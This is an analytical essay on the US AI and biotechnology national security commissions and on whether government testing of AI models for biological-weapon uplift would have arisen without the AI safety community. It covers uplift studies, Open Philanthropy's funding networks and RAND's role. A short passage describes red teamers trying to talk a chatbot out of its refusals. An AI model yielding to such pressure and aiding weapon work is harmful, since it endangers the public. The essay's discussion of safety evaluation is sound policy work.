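# Congressional commissions and the testing of AI for biological risk: would the defense establishment have got there alone?

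## The two commissions and what testing a model for biological risk means

Since 2018 Congress has set up two temporary advisory commissions whose work covered both artificial intelligence and biology. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI commission, or NSCAI) delivered its final report in March 2021. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (the biotechnology commission, or NSCEB) delivered its main report in April 2025 and will close at the end of 2026. Defense legislation created both, and both treated their subjects mainly as a contest with rival states, above all China, and as a matter of military and industrial strength.

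In the same years, a different group, known as the AI safety community, began asking whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and pressed for tests to find out. The community consists of researchers, nonprofits, funders and laboratory staff who organized around catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Governments and AI companies now run such tests. Would the defense establishment have developed them without that community's pressure? The records of the two commissions are the best place to look for an answer, because they show what people with a defense mandate proposed when Congress asked them to think about these technologies.

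### What a congressional commission is

No law defines the term "congressional commission". In *Congressional Commissions* (2026), the Congressional Research Service uses it for a temporary body that Congress creates to advise or commemorate, that reports to Congress, and that has some or all of its members chosen by members of Congress. The Service counts 174 created between 1989 and 2025. Most study a policy problem, write a report and disband.

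An advisory commission of this kind cannot carry out its own recommendations. Unlike a regulatory agency, it cannot write binding rules, and Congress does not have to act on its report or even reply. Critics complain that legislators use commissions to put off hard decisions and then ignore the results. Congress has occasionally given a commission's recommendations more force, most famously for military base closures, where the commission's list took effect unless Congress voted it down. Congress made no such arrangement for AI or biotechnology.

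The biotechnology commission's statute, which the U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) reprints as first enacted, let the commission hire staff and consultants, borrow employees from federal agencies, and obtain information directly from any department. It gave the commission no subpoena power and no authority over private companies. The commissioners could ask the Pentagon for a briefing on AI and biology, but they could not make an AI company hand over a model for testing.

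### The AI commission

Congress created the AI commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets policy for the Defense Department and authorizes its spending. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the key lawmaker behind the provision was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats.

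U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* opens by placing the new body "in the executive branch". When Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, he objected in his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2018) that, because members of Congress would appoint 12 of the 15 commissioners, the separation of powers kept the body out of the executive branch. He welcomed the commission and said that his administration would treat it as an independent entity. The executive branch filled the other three seats.

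NSCAI's *Final Report* describes the commissioners' task as recommending ways to advance AI to meet "the national security and defense needs of the United States". Congress had told them to look at competitiveness, technological advantage, international cooperation, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, and data standards, but not biology. The item on risk covered military uses of AI and their implications for international law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) noted when the act passed. It did not cover a private person misusing a commercial AI system, though the commissioners were free to read their brief broadly.

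Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. The other members were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. They began work in the spring of 2019. According to NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early fact sheet released through a freedom-of-information request, the final report was due in October 2020. The commissioners published the final report in March 2021, after an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. The commission closed in October 2021.

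### The biotechnology commission

The defense act for fiscal year 2022 created five commissions, including one on the war in Afghanistan. Section 1091 set up the biotechnology commission, this time in the legislative branch and with no members appointed by the executive branch. It had 12 members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each appointed two members, one from their own chamber and one from outside Congress. The four party leaders in the House and Senate appointed one each. Members from outside Congress had to be recognized experts in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. The two committee chairs jointly picked the commission's chair, and the two senior minority members jointly picked its vice chair.

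Congress tied the commission's purpose to the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense". It listed twelve matters for review, most of them about competitiveness, investment, workforce and the military's adoption of biotechnology. The two closest to misuse were the risks of military use of biotechnology and international standards for its tools, including "digital biosecurity". The words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in the section. The commission nonetheless examined the convergence of AI and biotechnology, as the Congressional Research Service recorded in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). It could do so because Congress had added a last item covering anything else the commissioners thought relevant to national security. The decision to take up AI therefore probably owed more to the commissioners and their staff than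 to Congress, which makes it important to know where they got their ideas.

Lawmakers had set a 45-day limit on appointments to the commission, after which an unfilled seat would lapse. Inside Defense reported that congressional leaders named eight members in March but took another nine months to announce the last four and the chair. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections* gives the full list. Jason Kelly, head of the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks, became chair, and Michelle Rozo, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, became vice chair.

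Under the original text, the final report was due two years after the commission's creation, in early 2024. The commissioners instead issued an interim report at about that time and their main report, with 49 recommendations, on April 8, 2025. In October 2024 Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who sits on the commission, proposed the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), which would have validated the late appointments, given the commission three and a half years for its report, and fixed its closing date at December 31, 2026. The bill would have extended a three-year deadline, so Congress had evidently already granted one extra year. Under the original rule, the commission would have closed 18 months after its final report, on about October 8, 2026.

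NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* now also gives December 2026 as the commission's end date. Kelly has left, and 11 members remain. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, is chair, and Rozo is still vice chair. Four members sit in Congress, two from each party, and the other seven, including Schmidt, come from industry, universities, and the defense and intelligence agencies. On September 24, 2026, the commission announced two bills on protecting biological data and infrastructure, according to *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (*National Law Review*, 2026).

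### How a proposal becomes law

A commission's proposal can become law only if a member of Congress introduces it, and it usually has to be part of a larger bill. Both commissions made this easier for legislators. The AI commission attached draft statutes and draft executive orders to its report. Four of the biotechnology commission's members are sitting legislators, who can introduce its proposals themselves.

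The larger bill is most often the annual defense act, because Congress passes one every year while most free-standing bills die in committee. For example, after the commission's April 2025 report, members of both chambers introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create a White House office to coordinate biotechnology policy. The bill did not pass on its own. Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican and a commissioner, then submitted it as an amendment to the defense act for fiscal year 2027, with Khanna among the co-sponsors, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*.

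Congress can turn a commission's proposals into law quickly. Proposals that the biotechnology commission made in May 2024 had cleared Congress by that December, as NSCEB announced in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). Congress adopted some of the AI commission's ideas in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, before the commission had finished its final report. By the biotechnology commission's own count, in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), legislators had taken up 32 provisions reflecting its recommendations by January 1, 2026, and 21 of them had become law. The commission has an interest in a high count, and "reflecting" is a loose standard, but even by a stricter one, the usual complaint that Congress ignores such bodies would clearly not apply to this commission.

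Proposals that become law through the defense act tend to be work for the military and the intelligence agencies. NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) lists four biotechnology provisions in the fiscal 2025 act that grew out of the commission's ideas, two directing the Defense Department and two the intelligence agencies. One sets up a "sandbox", a secure setting in which the department and private companies can develop uses for AI in biotechnology. The defense act can also carry business for other departments, so the commissions could have used it to order tests of commercial AI models, but such an order would have had to reach beyond the Armed Services Committees' usual jurisdiction. The federal center that tests AI models is in the Commerce Department, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

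### Two kinds of AI model

Discussions of biological risk from AI concern two kinds of system. A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is trained mainly on text and answers in plain language. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences or the shapes of molecules, and predicts or designs proteins, genes or other biological parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. According to NSCEB's main report, scientists have used it to predict hundreds of millions of structures, and work that once took months or years can now take a weekend.

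Chatbots and biological design tools differ in who can use them. The biotechnology commission's staff pointed out in NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) that anyone can put a question to a chatbot, whereas a design tool at that time required some knowledge of biology and computer science. The worry is therefore that a chatbot might help an amateur and that a design tool might extend what an expert can do. Specialists still divide the problem this way. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard study of biological threats by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, covers general-purpose models and biological AI tools in separate parts of its chapter on prevention.

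### Two kinds of test

People use "testing" for two largely unrelated activities. One is reliability testing, which checks that a system the government buys or builds works as intended. Defense officials call it TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The AI commission (NSCAI) gave it a chapter in its *Final Report*, under the heading of "justified confidence". Congress meant something similar when it told the biotechnology commission to consider the "test and evaluation" of biotechnology-enabled capabilities, because the phrase appears in a clause about helping the military acquire and adopt them.

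A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, in this case with biology. The model can belong to anyone, and the government need not plan to use it.

Evaluators often want to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other sources such as the internet. They give one group the internet and a similar group the internet plus the model, set both the same harmless task that requires skills similar to the harmful one, and subtract the first group's success rate from the second's. Evaluators also use red teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to find out what they can make a system do.

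Suppose the Army buys a chatbot to help its medical laboratories with questions about vaccines and infectious disease. A reliability team writes a thousand questions with known answers and checks how many the chatbot gets right. It also tries badly worded questions, and checks whether the chatbot admits uncertainty and whether technicians trust it when they shouldn't. The chatbot answers 97 percent correctly, the contract requires 95, and the Army accepts delivery.

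A second team tests whether the chatbot the Army accepted could help someone with bad intentions. Its red teamers pose as such a person and try to talk the chatbot out of its refusals. Its researchers recruit 80 volunteers with a little training in biology, and give half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet and the chatbot. With the internet alone, 12 of 40 finish the stand-in task. If 14 of 40 finish it with the chatbot as well, the measured uplift is five percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups so small. If 30 of 40 finish, the uplift is 45 points and the team has found something serious. The accurate knowledge of biology that helped the chatbot pass the Army's test is a large part of what makes it worrying, and an engineer who raised its score on that test might well increase the uplift too.

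The findings also go to different people. The Army can deal with a chatbot that gives wrong answers by refusing to buy it. But refusing one that can help a poisoner does not remove the danger if the company keeps selling it to everyone else. The Army's testers would also never have examined a model that the Army did not plan to buy. To test such a model, the government needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

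The terms "testing" and "red teaming" don't reliably show which kind of test someone has in mind. If the Army hired a red team to see whether an enemy could confuse its chatbot into giving medics bad advice, that would be reliability testing. An official who worries that a rogue technician might misuse the same chatbot is asking a dangerous-capability question about the government's own system. When a commission calls for "testing" or "red teaming", it therefore matters whose models it means and what the testers would look for.

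A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, here if the AI safety community had never pressed for tests of AI models for biological misuse. Nobody can rerun the years since 2018 without that pressure, so the answer can only be a judgment of how likely the defense establishment was to order such tests anyway, and how much later.

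## Three views on whether the defense route would have led to model testing

Hardly anyone has asked in print whether the defense establishment would have started testing AI models for biological misuse on its own. The writers who come closest were usually arguing about something else, such as one foundation's influence in Washington or whether researchers have exaggerated the biological danger from chatbots. Their work suggests three answers. The continuity argument is that the state would have tested models anyway. The rivalry argument is that a government preoccupied with China would have produced something else, or the same thing much later. The entanglement argument is that nobody can answer the question, because defense circles and the AI safety community were never separate enough to imagine one without the other.

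All three views are reconstructions to some degree. This section states each one in its strongest form, as a numbered series of premises, so that readers can see which step is weak.

### The continuity argument

1. American officials feared biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and did not need outsiders to explain the danger to them.
2. The AI commission connected AI with biological weapons in its final report of March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
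3. Once the public could ask a chatbot about laboratory work, officials responsible for biological defense would have wanted to know how much it could help an attacker, and they could find out only by testing it.
4. The government already had somewhere to do the testing. The AI commission had pointed to NIST as an agency that should develop ways of testing AI, and the federal AI testing center now sits there.
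5. The government would therefore have begun testing models at about the time it did, whether or not the AI safety community had pressed for it.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, though skeptics of the AI safety movement sometimes make the looser argument that any company that wants to sell a reliable product has to study how its models behave. That explains reliability testing better than misuse testing, because customers soon notice wrong answers but may never notice that a chatbot could help a poisoner. The argument therefore depends on the government's own motives.

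This view's best-supported premise is that officials have long feared biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defense, reviewed that history in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). The report covers the Soviet Union's enormous weapons program, the anthrax letters that followed the September 11 attacks, and the State Department's present concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. It also cites Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, who told senators in September 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with nonstate actors attempting biological attacks on a strategic scale. Its recommendations include regular, rigorous assessments of what general-purpose AI models can contribute at every stage of making and using a biological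 weapon.

Fear has not reliably led to action, however. CNAS put the deaths from COVID-19 at nearly 29 million, yet found that the United States had made only limited progress in guarding against something worse. It also described some experts who doubt that amateurs could build and spread a biological weapon, and who note that decades of warnings have passed without a major attack. An official who shared that view would have felt no urgency. The history shows that the government would probably have listened to a proposal to test chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would have made the proposal itself.

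Steph Guerra's career shows how an official could come to model testing through public health. In a podcast that RAND (2026) published, she said that she trained as a cancer biologist and had been in the federal government for about six months when the pandemic began and turned her toward biosecurity. She worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and then at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security vulnerabilities. Her account covers only her own path and does not establish who decided that NIST should do this work.

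The testing center's survival is also some evidence that the defense establishment would have come to model testing on its own. In 2025 the Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the center's name but kept the center at NIST, so officials with little sympathy for the AI safety community evidently saw some use in it. This evidence is limited, because keeping an existing center is easier than coming up with the idea for one.

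The finding that would most damage the continuity argument is that people with a defense mandate studied the link between AI and biological weapons, had the time and staff to follow it up, and still asked only for tests of the government's own systems. Premise 3 would then be false of the people it describes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, contains a claim that points this way. It credits the biotechnology commission with the judgment that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully raise the risk of biological weapons beyond that from information already on the internet. The survey cites the commission and two research papers for that one sentence, so it is hard to tell how much of the judgment is the commission's own. A low estimate of the present danger is also compatible with testing. CNAS thought that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal,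 but it still recommended regular assessments so that a change would not catch policymakers off guard.

### The rivalry argument

1. People who see AI and biology as a contest with China ask how the United States can stay ahead, so they propose more spending, better data, more trained workers and faster adoption by the military.
2. When they ask for tests, they mean reliability testing of systems that the government buys or builds, because a military that depends on AI needs it to work.
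3. Testing a private company's chatbot for what a criminal could do with it gives the United States no lead over China, and companies may complain that it slows them down.
4. The early public studies that made the danger look worth testing came from AI companies and from researchers outside government, many of them with ties to the AI safety community.
5. Without that community, the government would have started later, probably after an incident, and would at first have tested something else.

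*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* comes closest to an explicit statement. The essay appeared on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has made preventing AI catastrophe one of its main causes. It describes an imagined history in which no AI safety movement ever formed. Companies treat language models as office infrastructure, and nobody budgets for safeguards. A defense contractor joins the models to satellite imagery and sells the result as decision support. With no public argument about catastrophe to respond to, governments "regulate by case study": a transportation regulator demands human review of certain automated commitments, and a financial regulator wants a source for factual statements that a model produces. By the time people treat safety as urgent, it is probably too late.

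The author concedes that a story is not evidence. The story also removes much more than the pressure for biological testing, which is all that the question about the commissions requires. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind never exist, so powerful chatbots arrive later. Even the pressure for testing is hard to remove on its own, because some of it came from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the spread of the AI safety community's ideas from two small research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, into the AI companies and then into policy. They cite the AI Safety Institute at NIST as a sign that the ideas had reached government. The concepts they mean are general, such as "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.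 The community may well have given the institute its vocabulary, but that does not mean nobody else would have thought of testing chatbots for biological risk.

The references in the CNAS report are better evidence for premise 4. CNAS cited four pieces of work to support the statement that AI models might soon help bad actors acquire dangerous biological agents. The work came from OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND, and Emily Soice and colleagues, and none of it came from a federal agency. But the list covers only public work, so it would not show any secret testing by intelligence agencies or military laboratories.

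The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives an example of how the Pentagon combines AI and biology. The military's chemical and biological defense program and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a joint project on biosurveillance, the early detection of biological threats. This is a sensible goal for a defense department, but the project does not involve testing chatbots.

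Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make a related point from the opposite direction in *Mind the Gap*. They criticize the debate about AI and national security for focusing on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while armed forces were already adopting commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. One of their examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no existing model had used that much computing, so in their view the order in effect exempted the military's current uses.

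If military priorities had set that agenda, one would expect it to cover military uses more and biology less, which suggests that the concern with biology came from somewhere else. But Khlaaf and colleagues also associate the concern with national security directives, and a defender of the continuity argument could quote them to show that security officials cared about biological weapons all along. Their paper is about what the focus on such weapons crowded out, and it doesn't help much in explaining where that focus came from.

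Another reason to expect delay is that the evidence that testing is needed comes largely from testing itself. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but when researchers tested for this, they found that AI had already done so. An official who relied on the specialists' prediction would have seen no reason to start testing for years.

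The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* complicates premise 3. It argues that competition with China makes American dominance "essential" and warns that too much regulation could slow American innovation. Yet it calls for licensed private auditors to enforce biological safeguards on the most advanced models, with the government defining the required outcomes and NIST or its testing center supplying technical standards. It also treats a catastrophe as a national security failure, so a concern with rivalry can evidently lead someone to support testing. But the testing center already existed when the paper was written, and its proposal could build on that.

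Finding an earlier proposal of the same kind would weaken the rivalry argument much further. It would have to come from a defense planner who, with China in mind, asked the government to test privately owned models for biological misuse, and it would have to date from before the AI safety community made such tests a public issue.

### The entanglement argument

1. Some of the people who shaped federal policy on AI and biology had worked both in national security posts and in organizations that the AI safety community funded or led.
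2. One foundation paid for much of the research on which officials relied, and for some of the staff who advised them.
3. Officials with a defense mandate read that research and cited it.
4. To imagine the defense establishment without the AI safety community, one would have to say what those people would have done instead, which studies nobody would have written, and who would have advised Congress. Nobody can do this except by guessing.
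5. There was therefore no separate defense route, and there is no fact about where it would have led.

Journalists and politicians have gathered most of the evidence for this, usually to accuse someone. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays people with technical training to work in government. By 2023 fellows were working in Senate offices, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and RAND. One of them, a biosecurity specialist in Senator Todd Young's office, worked mainly on Young's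 duties as a member of the biotechnology commission.

Lazzaro (2023), who summarized the findings for *Fortune*, called the influence covert. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* is friendlier. It presents Horizon as an answer to Congress's habit of falling behind new technology, and notes that most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

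Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the program does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks from AI. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not require them to hold any particular view. Both supporters and critics thought the network had grown largely because Washington has so few staff with technical knowledge. Without Horizon, then, some of the same offices might have taken fellows from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which run similar programs, and those fellows might have given much the same advice.

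RAND is the hardest case to assign to one side. It has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s. Its chief executive at the time, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy gave the center $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Matheny then ran technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Alstott worked with him there, at both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, before both went to RAND. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity.

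RAND then helped the White House with the executive order of October 2023. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, told Matheny that RAND had apparently played an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4, which contained the reporting and testing provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate the month before. Cruz was trying to show that the order was an instrument of censorship, so his letter is a poor guide to the order's purpose. The match between the testimony and the order is easier to check, but it does not show who had the ideas first, because Alstott had recently left the White House and could have been repeating what his former colleagues already planned. A RAND spokesperson described RAND's help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

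The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* extends the chain to the federal AI testing center, which NIST created under the order. Estimates of Open Philanthropy's funding for RAND differ, with Politico reporting $15.5 million, Cruz $16 million and the Daily Beast $25 million, so none of these figures is reliable. It is still fair to say that former National Security Council officials, working at a defense research organization with a large grant from an AI safety funder, contributed to the order. Their contribution could therefore be credited equally well to the defense establishment or the AI safety community.

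The motives overlap too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, security hawks and effective altruists tend to back the same limits on selling advanced chips to China, the hawks because of China's military and the effective altruists because of uncontrolled AI. One Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those limits studied whether they could reduce "converged AI and bio risks", and it would be hard to say which agenda he was serving.

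Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Horizon's funding dates from 2022, after the AI commission had closed, so its fellows cannot have influenced that commission's report. Officials of the biotechnology commission attended a roundtable on AI and biology in June 2025, after the commission had published its main report. The Federation of American Scientists held the roundtable with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. One of Politico's critics, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, said that Open Philanthropy's network followed "the same playbook" as one built in Washington by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the AI commission. He evidently saw Schmidt's network as separate from Open Philanthropy's.

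The research that Open Philanthropy funded did not always reach the same conclusion. The blog post *Propaganda or Science* reviewed papers warning that freely downloadable AI models could help bioterrorists, and complained that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad ones. One reader agreed in a reply that the papers lacked the controlled experiments needed to settle the matter, but thought the post exaggerated in places. In another reply, Smith pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, acknowledges that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, provide a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. That share is weak evidence of how much of what defense officials read came from the same source.

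The last premise goes further than the others justify. Overlap makes the counterfactual uncertain, but a historian can still remove one cause at a time and ask, for example, whether RAND would have studied AI and biology without the $10 million for biosecurity. Refuting the argument altogether would require records showing that one side had the idea without the other's help. A memo ordering a test of a commercial model for biological misuse would be enough, if career officials had written it without dealing with organizations that Open Philanthropy funded or citing their work.

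### The four disputed points

Much of the disagreement is about what the commissions asked for. The rivalry argument's second premise is false if either commission asked the government to examine privately owned models for biological misuse. If both asked only for reliability testing, anyone making the continuity argument has to explain why people who saw the danger did not ask for the test that would measure it.

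The second question is whether Congress acted on any such request. Congress adopted many of the biotechnology commission's proposals, but proposals about vaccines or factories are not evidence about model testing. If Congress passed nothing on model testing, the continuity argument would be weaker but could still hold, because the executive branch can start testing on its own authority, as it did in 2023. Defenders of the argument would then have to show that officials would have done so without the drafts and studies that the AI safety community helped to supply.

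People also disagree about whether the commissions' ideas were independent. If a commission asked for the right kind of test, but its staff took the idea from papers that an AI safety funder had paid for, the request is evidence of the AI safety community's influence. Footnotes, lists of people consulted and staff members' earlier jobs are useful evidence of where an idea came from. Dates are the most useful, because a commission can't have borrowed an idea that didn't yet exist.

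The last dispute, over how much later the defense route would have produced testing, is the hardest to settle, and the answer matters more when models are improving quickly. At the 2025 roundtable, one participant observed that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. That lag arose even though the AI safety community was pressing hard. A few more months would have made little difference to what officials knew. With a delay of three or four years, the first official test might have examined a model that was far more capable than those companies were selling in 2023 and that the public had already been using for some time.

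## What the AI commission said about biology and testing, 2018 to 2021

The AI commission warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, and it proposed several ways of testing AI systems. None of those tests would have measured whether a model could help someone make such a weapon.

The commissioners unanimously approved their final report on March 1, 2021, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). VentureBeat put its length at 756 pages. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarized the report in one message, that the government had to start using AI quickly.

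Biology is a small part of NSCAI's work. In the draft completed in January 2021, the section on AI-enabled biotechnology fills about a page at the end of an eight-page chapter on emerging threats. The final report has the same 16 chapters, with almost identical titles, and its threats chapter opens with the same warning that the government is not prepared to defend the country in the AI era.

### How biology came into the commission's work

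Congress had asked the commissioners to advance AI, machine learning "and associated technologies", as NSCAI's *Preface* quotes the law. It had not asked them about biology, but the last phrase could cover almost any field in which people use AI. In the last chapter of their final report, titled "Associated Technologies", the commissioners argued that the United States had to see its lead in AI as one part of a competition across many emerging technologies. When Congress created the biotechnology commission at the end of 2021, it attached the same phrase to biotechnology, telling the new body to review "emerging biotechnology and associated technologies".

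The pandemic is the most likely reason the commissioners used their opening for biology. They started work before COVID-19 was known, and in 2020 they added a series of special papers on the pandemic to their planned reports. By January 2021 biology was one of the five main threats in the draft, which refers to the pandemic throughout. In the introduction the commissioners wrote that the pandemic and climate change were widening the definition of national security. Their examples of useful AI include forecasts of an outbreak's spread, sensors that detect COVID-19 early, and robots that let doctors see hospital patients remotely. The biotechnology section describes the global effects of a highly contagious pathogen, and its main Chinese example is a company that had expanded worldwide by selling COVID-19 tests.

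This supports one part of the continuity argument. The pandemic would have happened without an AI safety community, and a defense-minded commission working during it connected AI with biological weapons. The evidence that the pandemic prompted this connection is circumstantial, because the commissioners did not explain why they added the subject.

### What the commissioners feared

NSCAI listed five threats in the draft: disinformation, the harvesting of personal data, cyber attacks, attacks on AI systems, and AI-enabled biotechnology. The commissioners wrote that AI "will help create precisely engineered biological agents". They warned that AI might make it possible to engineer a pathogen for lethality or to target people with a particular genetic profile, and they called this "the ultimate range and reach weapon". They also expected AI to help enhance human intelligence and physical abilities,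 which rival states might pursue with fewer scruples than the United States.

The chapter has 35 footnotes, but none of them supports these claims about weapons. The two in the biotechnology section support statements about China and Russia. The commissioners did not explain what kind of AI system would help with a pathogen, at which stage, or how much. The passage is evidence that people with a defense mandate thought the danger worth announcing in 2021, but not that they had studied it closely.

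Most of what the commissioners wrote about China concerned data. BGI Group, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute, built and runs the Chinese government's national genetic database. By June 30, 2020, it had supplied more than 35 million COVID-19 test kits to 180 countries, including the United States, and had built 58 testing laboratories in 18 countries. The commissioners thought this business might give BGI access to genetic data from much of the world, and that such data, combined with a national push on AI, would make China a formidable competitor in biology. They did not want the United States to discover in ten years that BGI had become "the biotechnology equivalent of Huawei", the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment was in networks around the world before American officials mounted a serious campaign against it.

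That comparison is about losing an industry. A state could also use genetic data to design a weapon, which the commissioners evidently had in mind when they mentioned pathogens that target a genetic profile. But they did not separate the two dangers or say which they thought more likely. Countering a rival that sells the world its genetic tests takes investment and trade policy, while countering one that designs pathogens takes intelligence and biodefense.

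Their evidence on Russia was about its intentions. They cited its development of Novichok nerve agents, its use of them in assassination attempts, and the American government's doubts about Russian compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Novichok is a chemical weapon, so its use shows that Russia has been willing to break international norms, but not whether it could use AI in biology.

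The section names no terrorist group, criminal or lone amateur as a possible maker of such a weapon. This is odd, because the commissioners worried about such people in the draft's introduction. They wrote there that many AI tools were already public and that people without expertise could use them. They thought many uses of AI that matter for national security would need only modest resources and good but not great skill. They saw a growing likelihood that "rogue states, criminals, or terrorists" would use the technology recklessly, and gave fake videos, malware and cheap armed drones as examples. If they had applied the same reasoning to biology, they would have arrived at something close to the later worry about chatbots, that a widely available AI tool might let an unskilled person do what only an expert could do before.

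The AI commission ranked propaganda above biology. It called "most concerning" the prospect that adversaries would use AI to create "weapons of mass influence", propaganda tailored to millions of individuals at once.

### What they proposed on biodefense

The biotechnology section of NSCAI's draft ends by recommending a higher profile for biosecurity and biotechnology within the national security agencies. It proposes updating the National Biodefense Strategy, which the Trump White House had issued in 2018. The commissioners wanted the strategy to include "a wider vision of biological threats", such as human enhancement, the malicious use of genetic data, and new ways competitors might exploit a lead in biotechnology or biological data.

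The commission addressed this recommendation to "the government" and did not put any one agency in charge. All three examples in it concern what a rival might do with biotechnology. The existing strategy already dealt with deliberate attacks, so the commission may have seen no need to mention engineered pathogens again. But it also did not ask anyone to find out how much AI was adding to the danger. An official who took the recommendation seriously might have decided to find out anyway, since a strategy that mentions AI-designed pathogens raises the question of which AI systems can design them.

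### Testing as a way to get AI adopted

The commissioners treated testing at much greater length, and for a different purpose. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the official summary of chapter 7 of the final report, begins by warning that if AI doesn't work as designed, leaders will not adopt it, operators will not use it, Congress will not pay for it and the public will not support it. Testing was thus a means to the goal FedScoop had picked out, getting AI into use quickly. The argument lasted, and MeriTalk, which covers technology in government, later quoted a speaker who called justified confidence "the critical issue" in deploying AI widely.

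The term "justified confidence" comes from an international standard for software and systems published in 2019. Under the standard, people need good grounds for confidence in a system before they depend on it, and the more they depend on it, the stronger those grounds must be. This is a sensible rule for a buyer. An air force should test the software that flies its aircraft more carefully than the software that books its meeting rooms. But because the rule ties testing to reliance, it gives the government no reason to test a chatbot that no agency uses, however useful the chatbot might be to someone with bad intentions.

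The commissioners looked for failures that would concern a buyer. Object-recognition systems, for example, raise false alarms and miss real targets. AI systems are often brittle, meaning they fail near the limits of their abilities, and those limits are hard to predict. The systems can show unwanted bias, and attackers can fool them. People also trust them too much in some settings and too little in others. The commissioners concluded that traditional methods of testing military equipment were not good enough for such systems, and that agencies had no common measures of whether an AI system would perform as intended.

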